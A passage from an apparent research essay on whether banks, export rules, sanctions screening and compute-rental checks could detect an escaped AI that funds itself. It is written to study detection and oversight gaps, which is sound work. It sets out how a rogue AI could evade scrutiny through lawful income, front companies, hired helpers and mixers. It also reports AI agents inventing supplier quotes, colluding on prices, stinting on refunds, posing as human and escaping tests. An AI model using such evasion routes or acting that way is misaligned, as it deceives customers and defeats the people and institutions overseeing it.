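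The AI legislation database AGORA lists the proposal as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025. Even if the government adopted it, a rogue AI that used an American company as its cover would have no foreign identity for the supplier to verify.

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies in China and other listed countries from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of 23 places, including China, Macau, Russia and Iran.

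National Law Review estimates that the threshold equals 758 H100 processors, or 95 servers with eight each. The middle case, at 100 servers, is just above it. The similarity is a coincidence, but it shows that a government can ask suppliers to track customers at about this scale.

How the rule works is more relevant to rogue AI than what it targets. A chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. This gives sellers a strong reason to demand good records and data centres a reason to keep them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres which share work as a unified whole count together, so an operator cannot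 escape the threshold by spreading one group of customers over several linked sites.

The rule has large gaps when applied to a rogue AI. It does not cover data centres inside the United States. Customers are screened by where they have their headquarters and who owns them, so a British or American company that took its orders from an AI would pass. The ownership records might still help investigators who had already found a suspicious account, because they could ask the data centre who owned the customer using it.

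The rule may also change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule. The Bureau had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that authority, but Congress has not passed the bill.

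### Resellers, foreign suppliers and privacy

Resellers make any such check less reliable. A data centre may know only the company that leases a block of its servers, and that company may rent them by the hour to people the data centre doesn't know. Both US rules address this. The 2024 proposal extends to foreign resellers of American providers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule counts access through an intermediary as well as direct access. But checks still depend on the honesty and care of each reseller involved, and a small reseller has less to spend on them than a large cloud company.

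Foreign suppliers are a harder problem because an AI can rent from any country whose suppliers will take its money. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reported in October 2026 that a buyer in Beijing was offering 88,000 yuan a month for each H100 server and wanted 16 to 32 of them. At about seven yuan to the dollar, this is roughly $12,500, well below the cost at the US index price, although the terms may differ. The American rule has some influence abroad because it also applies to chips based on US technology in foreign data centres. However, it does not require those data centres to check whether a customer without links to the listed countries is what it claims to be.

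Innocent customers would also have to give identity documents to many more companies, some of which would store them badly, and people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents who run a website, might lose it. The breadth of the 2024 proposal strengthens this objection. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, call its definition of infrastructure "expansive" because it includes services that merely relay or direct internet traffic. They also describe the requirements as potentially burdensome and similar to those in finance.

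A rule that applied only to rentals of, say, eight or more AI processors would avoid most of these drawbacks, since few dissidents need an H100 server. The rule would cover all three cases but miss the agent that pays by use, which rents no AI processors itself. The companies that sell access to models would have to check for that agent, and because it spends only $20 a day, they would need to examine a very large number of customers to find it.

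### Changing prices

Computing hardware usually gets cheaper with age, and lower prices would make the amount of money involved a weaker signal. The H100 price would have to fall by a factor of about 21 before a year of the small case cost $10,000, which would take between four and five years if prices halved every year. Better software could have the same effect sooner, since a model that needs a quarter of the processors costs a quarter as much to run at the same hourly price.

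In 2026, however, rental prices for AI chips rose. Asianet Newsable, citing figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis found a similar rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

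Higher prices increase a rogue AI's bill but don't necessarily make the AI easier to find, because every other customer's bill rises too. Detection depends on how the AI's spending compares with that of ordinary firms, which are also using more AI. An alert for any company that spends over $15,000 a month on servers would catch the small case today, along with every honest company that rents the same machine. It would miss the small case if prices fell by only 13%.

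## What lawful earnings would hide

An AI with a bill of $17,500 a month needs an income, and banks routinely ask customers where their money comes from. Controls on money laundering depend on the answer. Laundering means disguising the proceeds of a crime, so banks look for signs of disguise, such as takings too large for the business to have plausibly earned or money that passes through several companies for no commercial reason. An AI that earned its money from lawful work that customers wanted would have no such proceeds to disguise. If a reviewer asked about a deposit, the company holding the account could produce a genuine invoice to a real client.

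Nearly three quarters of the European terrorist cells that Oftedal studied had some lawful income, so lawful income alone would not distinguish an AI from a terrorist cell. An AI would differ in how much it had to earn and how many people might pay it, and no real person would be doing the work.

### A crime defined by purpose

Terrorists can use clean money, so governments created an offence that depends on what the money is for. The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, adopted in December 1999, defines funds as assets of every kind, however acquired, so a salary counts as much as the takings of a robbery. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Focus 2003* (2003), a person commits the offence by unlawfully and wilfully providing or collecting funds, directly or indirectly, while intending or knowing that all or part of the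 money is to be used for certain acts.

The acts include crimes under earlier treaties, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, and any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone spent the money on an attack.

There appears to be no comparable offence of financing a rogue AI. The convention applies to persons, and an AI is not a person in law. A human helper could commit the offence, but only if they knew or intended that the money would pay for a terrorist act. Someone who knowingly helped an AI fund a bombing would be covered, but someone who helped it rent servers to keep running and copy itself probably would not, however dangerous the AI was.

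Laundering law would not fill this gap, because it generally applies only to the proceeds of crime. But in the United States, sending money across the border to promote certain crimes, including computer fraud, can count as laundering even if the money was earned lawfully. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the sender intended to promote such a crime.

A bank can file a suspicious activity report without naming a crime, so it could report an AI's account even if it had no offence to point to. In practice, a bank would have reason to report money it could not explain, but honest work provides an explanation. If the company's owner could not say who did the work or who the clients were, the bank would have more to report, and would probably describe the company as a suspected front.

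A new offence of knowingly funding an AI outside its developer's control would let prosecutors charge human helpers and might give banks clearer grounds for freezing an account. It would probably do little to help detect such an AI early. Terrorist financing was already a crime for much of the period Oftedal studied, and the cells' finances still looked ordinary. Legislators would also have to define the offence narrowly enough to exclude researchers who give an AI agent a bank account as an experiment.

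### Honest work under a false name

An AI could do good work and still deceive the client about who did it. If a company openly sells work done by AI, the client knows what they are buying. But if the AI invents a freelancer with a photograph and ten years of experience, it wins the contract by lying, which may be fraud even if the client is happy with the result.

US law on this point has become stricter. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction of a contractor who had lied about using a disadvantaged business as a supplier. Prosecutors did not have to show that he meant to cause the client a financial loss. The lie must still be material, meaning that it could have influenced the client's decision. A client who wanted a logo might not care who drew it, but one who gave Daniel access to customer records would probably care who was doing the work.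 A person who knowingly lent an AI a name could be convicted, although the AI itself could not.

An AI may also misrepresent itself without planning to defraud anyone. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius, an AI running a vending machine in the offices of the AI developer Anthropic, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

If the sale was fraudulent, the fee is the proceeds of a crime and money laundering law applies to it. But the bank's records look the same either way, because the same client pays the same fee for the same work. The bank would need someone else to discover the fraud first. North Korean remote workers, for example, have used borrowed or invented identities to draw salaries from American companies.

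### What AI agents can earn from freelance work

This matters only if an AI can earn enough to support itself. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It tests AI agents on 240 real projects from Upwork freelancers, worth $143,991 in total, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project paid $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human experts compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects for which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

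When the test appeared in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 of 240 projects that experts had judged by then. The leaderboard has no scores for newer models, so the best current agent may well do better.

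At a success rate of 15.8%, an AI that attempted $200 jobs would earn about $32 per attempt, and would lose money if the computing cost more than that. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project and most other models up to $50, though many attempts presumably cost less. The average project paid $632.60, much more than the median, and an AI attempting projects at that price would earn about $100 per attempt if success did not depend on the price. Freelance work may therefore have been close to break-even for a hosted model in mid-2026.

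The table below estimates how many jobs an AI would need each month to cover its running costs, using the $200 median and Fable 5's success rate.

| Rogue AI | Running cost per month | Paid jobs needed | Jobs attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays by use | $600 | 3 | 19 |
| Small case | $17,500 | 88 | 554 |
| Middle case | $1.75 million | 8,750 | 55,400 |

The first row is optimistic, because $600 spread over 19 attempts leaves only $32 for each. The second is probably optimistic too, because a model that fits on one server is likely to be weaker than Fable 5. At the 2.5% success rate of late 2025, it would need about 3,500 attempts a month. Judging by the third row, an AI with 100 servers could not realistically cover its costs with small freelance jobs and would need a product it could sell to many customers at once.

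An AI could improve these odds by choosing work that suits it. Scale Labs reports that the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Software work is also promising. In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a test built from more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed work worth about $400,000, and current models are much better programmers.

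Both tests leave out much of a freelancer's job. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. A real freelancer has to win the contract against other bidders and find out what a vague client wants. But a real client may ask for corrections to work that the test would record as a failure.

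The market for simple work is also shrinking, partly because clients can now use AI themselves. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% year on year in the first quarter, but the average contract paid 13% less.

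Larger projects may be a better prospect for an AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found bigger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. But Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking ask for expert experience. An AI with no real work history would find those projects harder to get unless it invented one.

### What AI agents can earn from a business

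An AI might instead run its own business. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, created a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock and prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, and handles refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that each agent starts with $500 and that Anthropic's Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87.

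That is a profit of about $10,700 a year, which would cover an agent's model access at $20 a day but only about 5% of the cost of the small case. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

Real shops have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a shop in San Francisco. Observer reports that the lease costs $7,500 a month and the shop had two human employees. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in around $20,000 and spent about the same amount on AI alone. That left none of the takings for rent, wages or stock, and just over $60,000 of the starting money remained.

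Luna's mistakes included charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The shop also relied heavily on its staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes one clerk as saying it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist.

A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona has similar problems. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

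These shops are experiments, and an AI that only wanted money would do better with an online business, which would avoid the rent and most of the staff. But the shops show that running an AI can be expensive even when someone else owns the processors. Luna's bill averaged about $4,000 a month, nearly seven times the $600 assumed for an agent that pays by use. An agent busy enough to run a business might therefore need considerably more income than one that only keeps itself running.

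The evidence so far suggests that a cheap agent might support itself through lawful work, while an AI on its own servers would struggle. That could change quickly, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. An AI that cannot earn enough would have to steal, borrow, find a backer or spend money it already had. All but the last involve another person or company that might notice.

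### More work than one person can do

A successful AI would have a different problem because its income could be too large for the person whose name was on it. At the median of 11.5 hours each, the 88 jobs that pay for the small case would take a human professional about 1,000 hours a month. Using the average price and the average time of 28.9 hours instead gives about 800 hours. Both estimates equal the work of five or six full-time people.

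A freelance website records the jobs and could notice that one person had delivered so much work. A bank would see only an income of $17,500 a month, which is high for a freelancer but not absurd. Bilal Abdulla's hospital salary was much smaller and matched what his bank knew about him. For the AI's income to match as well, its owner on paper would need a plausible profession.

The number of clients might also be hard to see in the AI's bank records. Someone who works for 88 clients through one website receives money from one payer, because the website collects the fees and passes them on. Direct clients would appear as separate payers, but many small businesses have dozens of those. If the AI divided its work among several websites or trades, its income might look odd for one person but normal for a small agency.

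An agency normally has staff, however, so its records show wages, payroll taxes and perhaps office rent. An AI's company would have the income of five or six workers but almost no payroll, and much of its money would go to a computing supplier. That combination would be more informative than the income alone, but it is still weak evidence. A human owner who uses AI to do the work of five people would have similar accounts, and so would a company that hires contractors abroad.

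A bank could learn more by asking to speak to someone who did the work. A terrorist with a job can pass that test because he is in fact a doctor or a warehouse worker. An AI would need a person to speak for it, and that person would have to explain work they had never done. Banks rarely ask this of customers who pay their bills and send real invoices.

### Victims and dissatisfied customers

Criminal income often comes from a victim, who can report it. Someone who loses money to a fake investment website can give the police the number of the account they paid, and investigators can trace the money from there. A satisfied customer has no reason to report a payment, so an AI that earned its money by doing good work would not give investigators this starting point.

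Some crimes produce no prompt complaint. Drug buyers, for example, seldom report the seller. Criminal income also does not seem to have reliably exposed the cells that Oftedal studied. But an AI would need money every month, and fraud on that scale would create many more victims than one robbery or a few false loan applications.

Lawful work can lead to complaints too, especially if it is bad. In the small case, an AI with Fable 5's success rate would fail about 466 of its 554 jobs each month. The early agents in the Remote Labor Index mostly failed because their work was amateurish or incomplete. In a more recent project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client needed was malformed.

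An AI could try to check its work and deliver only what was good enough, but it might misjudge the quality. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human experts. The judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while the experts accepted 6.25%. An AI with similar judgment would send many clients work that they would reject.

These clients would complain mainly to the freelance website, which might withhold the fee, lower the freelancer's rating or close the account. If the website held clients' money until they accepted the work, the bank would never see the failed jobs. Even clients who demanded refunds through their card companies would be describing a bad freelancer, so their complaints could end the AI's income without revealing that the freelancer was an AI.

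Pressure to make a profit could produce more serious complaints. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a competitive version of the vending simulation in which Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to negotiate lower prices, joined schemes to coordinate prices and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. At one point, Opus 5 had recognised that price-fixing might be illegal. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more money in tests.

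Unlike simulated ones, real customers and suppliers can take a complaint to a bank, a regulator or a court. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would therefore have a reason to pay refunds and deal honestly, even if that reduced its profits. If it meant to run for years, it would have to keep its customers content throughout, whereas a terrorist cell two months from an attack has less reason to care about complaints, because it may be gone before anyone investigates them.

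## Links to people and groups already under suspicion

An AI that did honest work and paid its refunds would give a bank little reason to question its income, but the bank might still notice who the AI paid or who paid it. A £200 transfer between two friends looks ordinary until the bank learns that police suspect one of them of recruiting for a terrorist group. Links like this have exposed some terrorist cells, but a rogue AI would probably have fewer of them.

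### How name screening works

The lists that banks use for name screening mostly come from governments through specialist vendors, and software compares them with the bank's records as text. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes two main controls in its *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019). Customer screening covers the people and companies a bank deals with, including the companies' owners. Banks run it when a relationship begins and repeat it at intervals, so a customer who passed in March can produce a match in June if a government listed them in between. Transaction screening covers the parties to a payment.

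Exact matching would miss too many people, because names have several spellings, especially when they come from another alphabet. Banks therefore use "fuzzy" matching, which also accepts near matches. If a list contains "Mohamed Khalil", the software may raise an alert for a customer called "Muhammad Khaleel". A reviewer then compares dates of birth and addresses to see whether they are the same man. A looser setting catches more suspects whose names are misspelt, but also flags more innocent people. The Wolfsberg Group accepts that screening can never detect every risk, because text can be altered in so many ways without changing its meaning.

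With a rogue AI, it is hard to know what to put on the list. The model's name would be useless, because it would mostly match customers paying for a subscription. The AI's account would be in its nominal owner's name, which screening could find only after someone had connected it with the AI. A bank would not have to wait for a government to make that connection, since banks can screen for names from their own research as well as those on official lists.

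The law may also limit putting software on a sanctions list. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains that a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024, holding that the service's immutable smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter, are not the "property" of a foreign national or entity. According to K2 Integrity's *The Tornado Cash Delisting and Sanctions Compliance Implications for Crypto*, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025, though Congress could still change the law.

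The ruling leaves open whether the Treasury could list a wallet that an AI controls, because a wallet holds money that someone can spend. But the law was written for property in which a foreign person or body has an interest, and an AI is neither. The Treasury would have a stronger legal case for listing a foreign company that acted for the AI.

### Following links from a seed

To find the associates of someone on a list, an investigator starts from that person as a seed and works outwards:

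1. Take an account that belongs to the suspect.
2. Add every account that has exchanged money with it or shares an address, phone or device with it.
3. Score the new accounts by how closely they are connected to the seed.
4. Repeat the process from the new accounts, starting with the highest scores.
5. Stop when there are too many accounts to examine.

The number of linked accounts grows quickly with each step. If each account has 20 contacts, the first step reaches 20 accounts, the second up to 400 and the third up to 8,000. The numbers would be lower where contacts overlap. A reviewer who examined ten accounts a day would need 40 working days for the 400 accounts and 800 for the 8,000.

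Scoring helps the reviewer decide where to begin. One simple method gives the seed one point, splits it equally among the seed's contacts, and then splits each contact's share equally among its own contacts. Each of the 20 direct contacts receives 0.05 points. An account two steps away receives 0.0025 points for each route that leads to it, so an account linked to four of the seed's contacts receives 0.01 and ranks higher.

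The method also gives little weight to links through very busy accounts. Suppose one of the seed's contacts is a hosting firm with 10,000 customers. Each customer receives only 0.000005 points, because using the same hosting firm is very weak evidence that two people know each other.

A real search can grow much larger than the example when some contacts have many links of their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used to map the networks of suspected attackers by following links between telephone numbers. According to the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the government used 14 court orders in 2018 to collect 434 million call records, some of them duplicates, on more than 19 million numbers. The searches went only two steps from each suspect. Reaching the average of about 1.4 million numbers per order in two steps would require every number to have nearly 1,200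 contacts. Few people call that many others, so businesses with many callers probably account for much of the total.

Landau and Lubin (2020) argue that the programme had already lost almost all its value by the time Congress authorised it in 2015, because the terrorist threat and communications technology had changed. The NSA later decided not to seek its renewal.

The US Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program searches records from Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. The Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* states that staff must already have information connecting the subject of a search with terrorism. They cannot mine the data for suspicious patterns or watch payments as they happen. Swift adds that the Treasury may not search for evidence of other crimes, such as money laundering.

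By the end of 2022, the programme had given European governments more than 160,000 leads. The Treasury credits it with helping to discover planned attacks, but six of the seven cases the Treasury lists are attacks that took place. The list is therefore better evidence that the programme helps to trace terrorists than that it finds them early. The programme's rules would bar investigators from using it against a rogue AI with no connection to terrorism, even if they knew one of the AI's accounts.

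### How beliefs and contacts expose cells

The authorities often notice terrorists because their beliefs bring them into contact with people already under suspicion. Khalid Zerkani, a recruiter in Brussels, persuaded dozens of Belgians to go and fight in Syria in 2013 and 2014. He encouraged his followers to rob people and used the proceeds to pay for journeys, including €5,000 for one traveller. An investigator who started from Zerkani would soon have found many of his recruits. Travel also leaves traces, such as cash withdrawals near Turkey's border with Syria, and training abroad can connect a cell with a camp under surveillance.

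Shared donors are another link. Bauer and Levitt, in *Funding in Place* (2020), argue that al-Qaida's reliance on outside donations and charities made the group much easier to detect and disrupt. They report that the annual budget of its core organisation fell from about $30 million before September 2001 to less than $1 million by 2010. They also object to judging financial intelligence by banks' suspicious activity reports alone, because police and intelligence services use payment records to follow people they already suspect.

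This defence of following links is fair, but it applies less to cells that fund themselves. Bauer and Levitt note that a lone attacker inspired by propaganda costs the organisation nothing, so there may be no payment to follow. The higher success rate of self-financed cells in Europe (53% against 21%) is consistent with this, though it has other possible explanations.

US authorities seem to have learned of more plots through people than through payments. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, examined 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The authorities or the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of them. The main causes were surveillance (36.2%), informants (28.7%), tips from the community (13.8%) and interventions at the scene (12.8%), with tips from families accounting for another 3.2%.

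START has no category for financial evidence. A bank report may have prompted some of the surveillance, and public sources may omit what only intelligence agencies know. But the stage at which the authorities discovered the plots also suggests that financial evidence played a small role. Of the 114 plots with enough information, the authorities discovered 61 when the plotters communicated their intentions and only 13 while the plotters were acquiring the means to attack, when a bank would have the most to notice.

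An earlier study, RAND's *Building on Clues*, stresses police work and public vigilance. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the study, 68 of 86 known plots and attacks against US targets failed because someone intervened, and 80% of the clues came from law enforcement or the public. The two studies probably share many cases, so they are not independent evidence.

### The links an AI lacks

No government has listed an organisation of rogue AIs, and an AI would not need to belong to one. It would not travel to a training camp or depend on donors, and it need not share a creed with any humans. A jihadi may give to a particular charity or visit a particular preacher, but there would be no equivalent for an AI that wanted to keep running or to finish a task its developer had cancelled.

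A rogue AI would have no personal history before its release, so police would find no criminal past like Mohammed Merah's and no former cellmate. Developers may know a lot about how a model behaved in tests, but that knowledge would not link it to any bank account.

The closest human comparison is a terrorist who acts alone. START classified only 14% of plots as the work of true lone wolves, who had no outside direction or face-to-face contact with fellow plotters. Among definite and possible lone wolves combined, 63.2% had at least some success. Even these people had relatives, neighbours or colleagues who might have noticed a change in them, whereas no one lives with an AI.

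The contacts an AI did have would mostly be uninformative. It would pay hosting firms and model providers, and a freelance website might pay it. Each has thousands of other customers, so the scoring method would give links through them almost no weight. An investigator can learn much more from a payment to a little-known recruiter, because few innocent people make such payments.

An AI also has less need to tell anyone what it intends. But an agent that uses a hosted model sends its plans to the company that runs the model, because the model does the planning. That company might find the equivalent of a terrorist's message revealing a plot. An AI running on its own servers would not expose its plans in this way, and a bank would not see them in either case.

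Some links could still arise through people. If an AI used a mule account whose owner had a fraud conviction, its transactions would be linked to someone with a criminal record. Some people might also help an AI because they believed in its goals or felt attached to it. If they discussed this online, police would have a group of sympathisers to watch, much as they do with terrorism.

### Help that an AI would have to buy

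Without such sympathisers, an AI would have to pay for help that terrorist cells often get free. Supporters may house a cell's members, drive them or lend them money, as another doctor did for Bilal Abdulla. An AI might need someone to open an account, answer the bank's questions or sign for a delivery. Paying one helper $1,000 a month would add about 6% to the $17,500 bill in the small case, but it would more than double the costs of an agent that spends $600.

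Each payment connects the AI's account with a person whom police can question, and this link matters more than the extra money. That person might also come forward without being asked. A hired helper would owe an AI no loyalty, and so would have fewer personal reasons to stay silent than a terrorist's relatives. *Community reporting*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes an Australian study in which people who considered reporting someone close to them felt guilt and a sense of betrayal.

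But a helper might not know that there was anything to report. They might never meet their employer, and might assume it was a person who preferred to work by email. Even if they became suspicious, they would have wages to lose and might not know whom to tell. The Australian study found that people were unsure how to report suspected extremism, and that one agency sometimes passed them on to another. It would probably be harder to know which agency should handle a report that someone's employer might be a computer program.

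Hiring people would also make an AI's operation easier for undercover officers to infiltrate. An officer joins a terrorist cell by pretending to share its beliefs, which can take months. If an AI hired people online, the officer could apply for the job, but would first have to pick out the AI's advertisement from the many posted by ordinary employers.

### What could serve as a seed

The first useful seed for an AI would probably come from outside the banks. The table lists the main possible sources and how the information could reach a bank.

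| Possible seed | Who would have it first | Route to a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Account or access key in an incident report | The AI's developer, or the company that issued the key | Police, or the report itself if it includes the payment details |
| Stolen card or password | The victim | Card victims usually tell their bank, but a company may keep a stolen password to itself |
| Server known to host the AI | The hosting firm | Police, who can demand the billing records |
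| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever first connects the wallet with the AI | An exchange, or a firm that labels suspicious wallets |
| Hired person | The person, and the website or app that pays them | The person's own report, or police who question them |

Some of these seeds are more useful to a bank than others. A bank can search for an account number immediately. An access key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model, never appears in a payment record, so the company that issued it must first find the customer who pays the bill. A hosting firm must do the same for a server. If an incident report mentions "compromised credentials" without identifying them, a bank has nothing to search for.

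Wallets are easier to share because most blockchains publish every payment. Once someone has linked a wallet to an AI, every exchange can check whether its own customers have dealt with that wallet. The AI could use a mixer to hide where its money went, but a payment into a mixer itself gives an exchange reason to ask questions.

### Sharing AI incident data with banks

The United States created a new channel between banks and AI companies in 2026, but its purpose was cybersecurity. An executive order of 2 June required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that banks had warned the Treasury that advanced models could leave payment systems vulnerable. PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026) reported the launch in July.

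National Law Review's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the clearinghouse's tasks as coordinating the search for software flaws, confirming them and distributing fixes. This work could make it harder for an AI to break into a bank, but it would not identify which of the bank's customers was fronting for an AI. The published tasks do not mention suspect accounts or wallets.

The clearinghouse could be a starting point for sharing them, since it already involves the AI industry and belongs to the same department as FinCEN. Bankers want information from it. In ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026), the head of the American Bankers Association asks for "timely access to actionable threat intelligence". He was discussing software flaws and cyberattacks, but an account number would also fit the phrase he used.

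Participation is voluntary, however. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner's objection that a purely voluntary system would put banks at risk. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that disclosed its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. An AI developer might have the same worry about disclosing that its model had escaped and opened an account.

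Older rules help only in part. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information with one another about suspected terrorist financing or money laundering. AI developers and most hosting firms cannot use it because they are not financial institutions. Police can use section 314(a) only in cases of suspected terrorism or money laundering. To investigate an AI that earned its money honestly, police would probably have to subpoena banks individually.

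Banks and regulators have so far concentrated on AI agents whose principals they know. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that several banks restricted what their own agents could access after OpenAI's agents escaped from tests in 2026. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators are asking banks whether they can monitor such agents and shut them down. These measures protect a bank from its own software but would not help it recognise a customer who takes orders from someone else's software.

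### When the developer already knows

When a developer already knows that its model has escaped, financial records can help to trace the model, but the first warning came from somewhere else. The same is true of terrorism. When the Dutch financial intelligence unit gave banks a list of suspected jihadists, the suspicion had not come from the banks.

But tracing can still happen early enough to matter. A developer may know that a model has escaped without knowing where it went or whether it has copied itself. If investigators use a single payment to find the AI's servers before it does serious harm, the bank's records will have helped even though the bank didn't notice anything suspicious.

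The person with the first lead may also not know that it concerns an AI. Suppose a company reports a stolen card, and its bank finds that someone used the card to rent a server. The hosting firm examines the server and discovers an agent that no one admits to running. The developer might then learn of the problem from a fraud inquiry. This route works only if the AI commits a crime and the victim reports it, so it would miss an AI that rented the server with its own money.

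Anyone can download and run a model with public parameters, and its developer cannot monitor every copy. If an unmonitored copy acted against its user's wishes, investigators' first lead would have to come from the user, a hosting firm or a victim.

A developer that does know must also decide when to tell others. It might first want to find out what happened, consult its lawyers and fix the weakness that let the model out. By the time the developer released an account number, the AI might have moved its money.

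## How fast money is raised and how long reports take

A correct report can still arrive too late. US law gives a bank weeks to file, and the customer can keep earning and spending while the bank reviews the alert and writes its report. How much this delay matters depends on how fast a rogue AI could grow.

### From the alert to the investigator

The US rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, published online in the eCFR, gives a bank 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If the bank has no suspect, it can take up to 30 more days to identify one, for a maximum of 60. A bank that doubted a software company's hosting payments would already have a suspect, the company's owner on paper, so the 30-day deadline would normally apply. The eCFR also gives 30 days to money services businesses, which include most US cryptocurrency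 exchanges.

According to BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock*, the 30 days start when the bank concludes from its review that it knows or has reason to suspect something reportable, not when the alert is raised. If the software flags a hosting bill on 1 March and a reviewer decides on 22 March that she cannot explain it, the bank has until 21 April to file, 51 days after the alert.

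Filing a report does not stop the money from moving, because the rule requires the bank to tell the authorities but not to freeze the account. The bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately about urgent violations, such as a continuing money laundering scheme, but an unexplained hosting bill is unlikely to qualify as urgent.

Once a report is filed, there is no deadline for acting on it. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, and produced about 540 analytical reports. Investigators at other agencies can search the database, but they often search for a name they already have. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority had filings from banks or other businesses on the main subject of 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, but only 11.7% of their cases began with a filing.

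Among five FBI programmes, international terrorism had the lowest share of active investigations linked to suspicious activity reports or reports of large cash transactions. Its share was 15.1%, compared with 47.6% for organised drug crime. A report about a rogue AI's account could therefore go unread until something else led an investigator to search the database for the account owner's name.

### The disruption of November 2026

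The filing deadline can also slip. On 18 November 2026, companies that send reports to FinCEN in automated batches found that the connection had failed. One of them, Hummingbird, still had reports queued a week later, according to Eurasia Review's *Money Moves Faster Than The Warning*.

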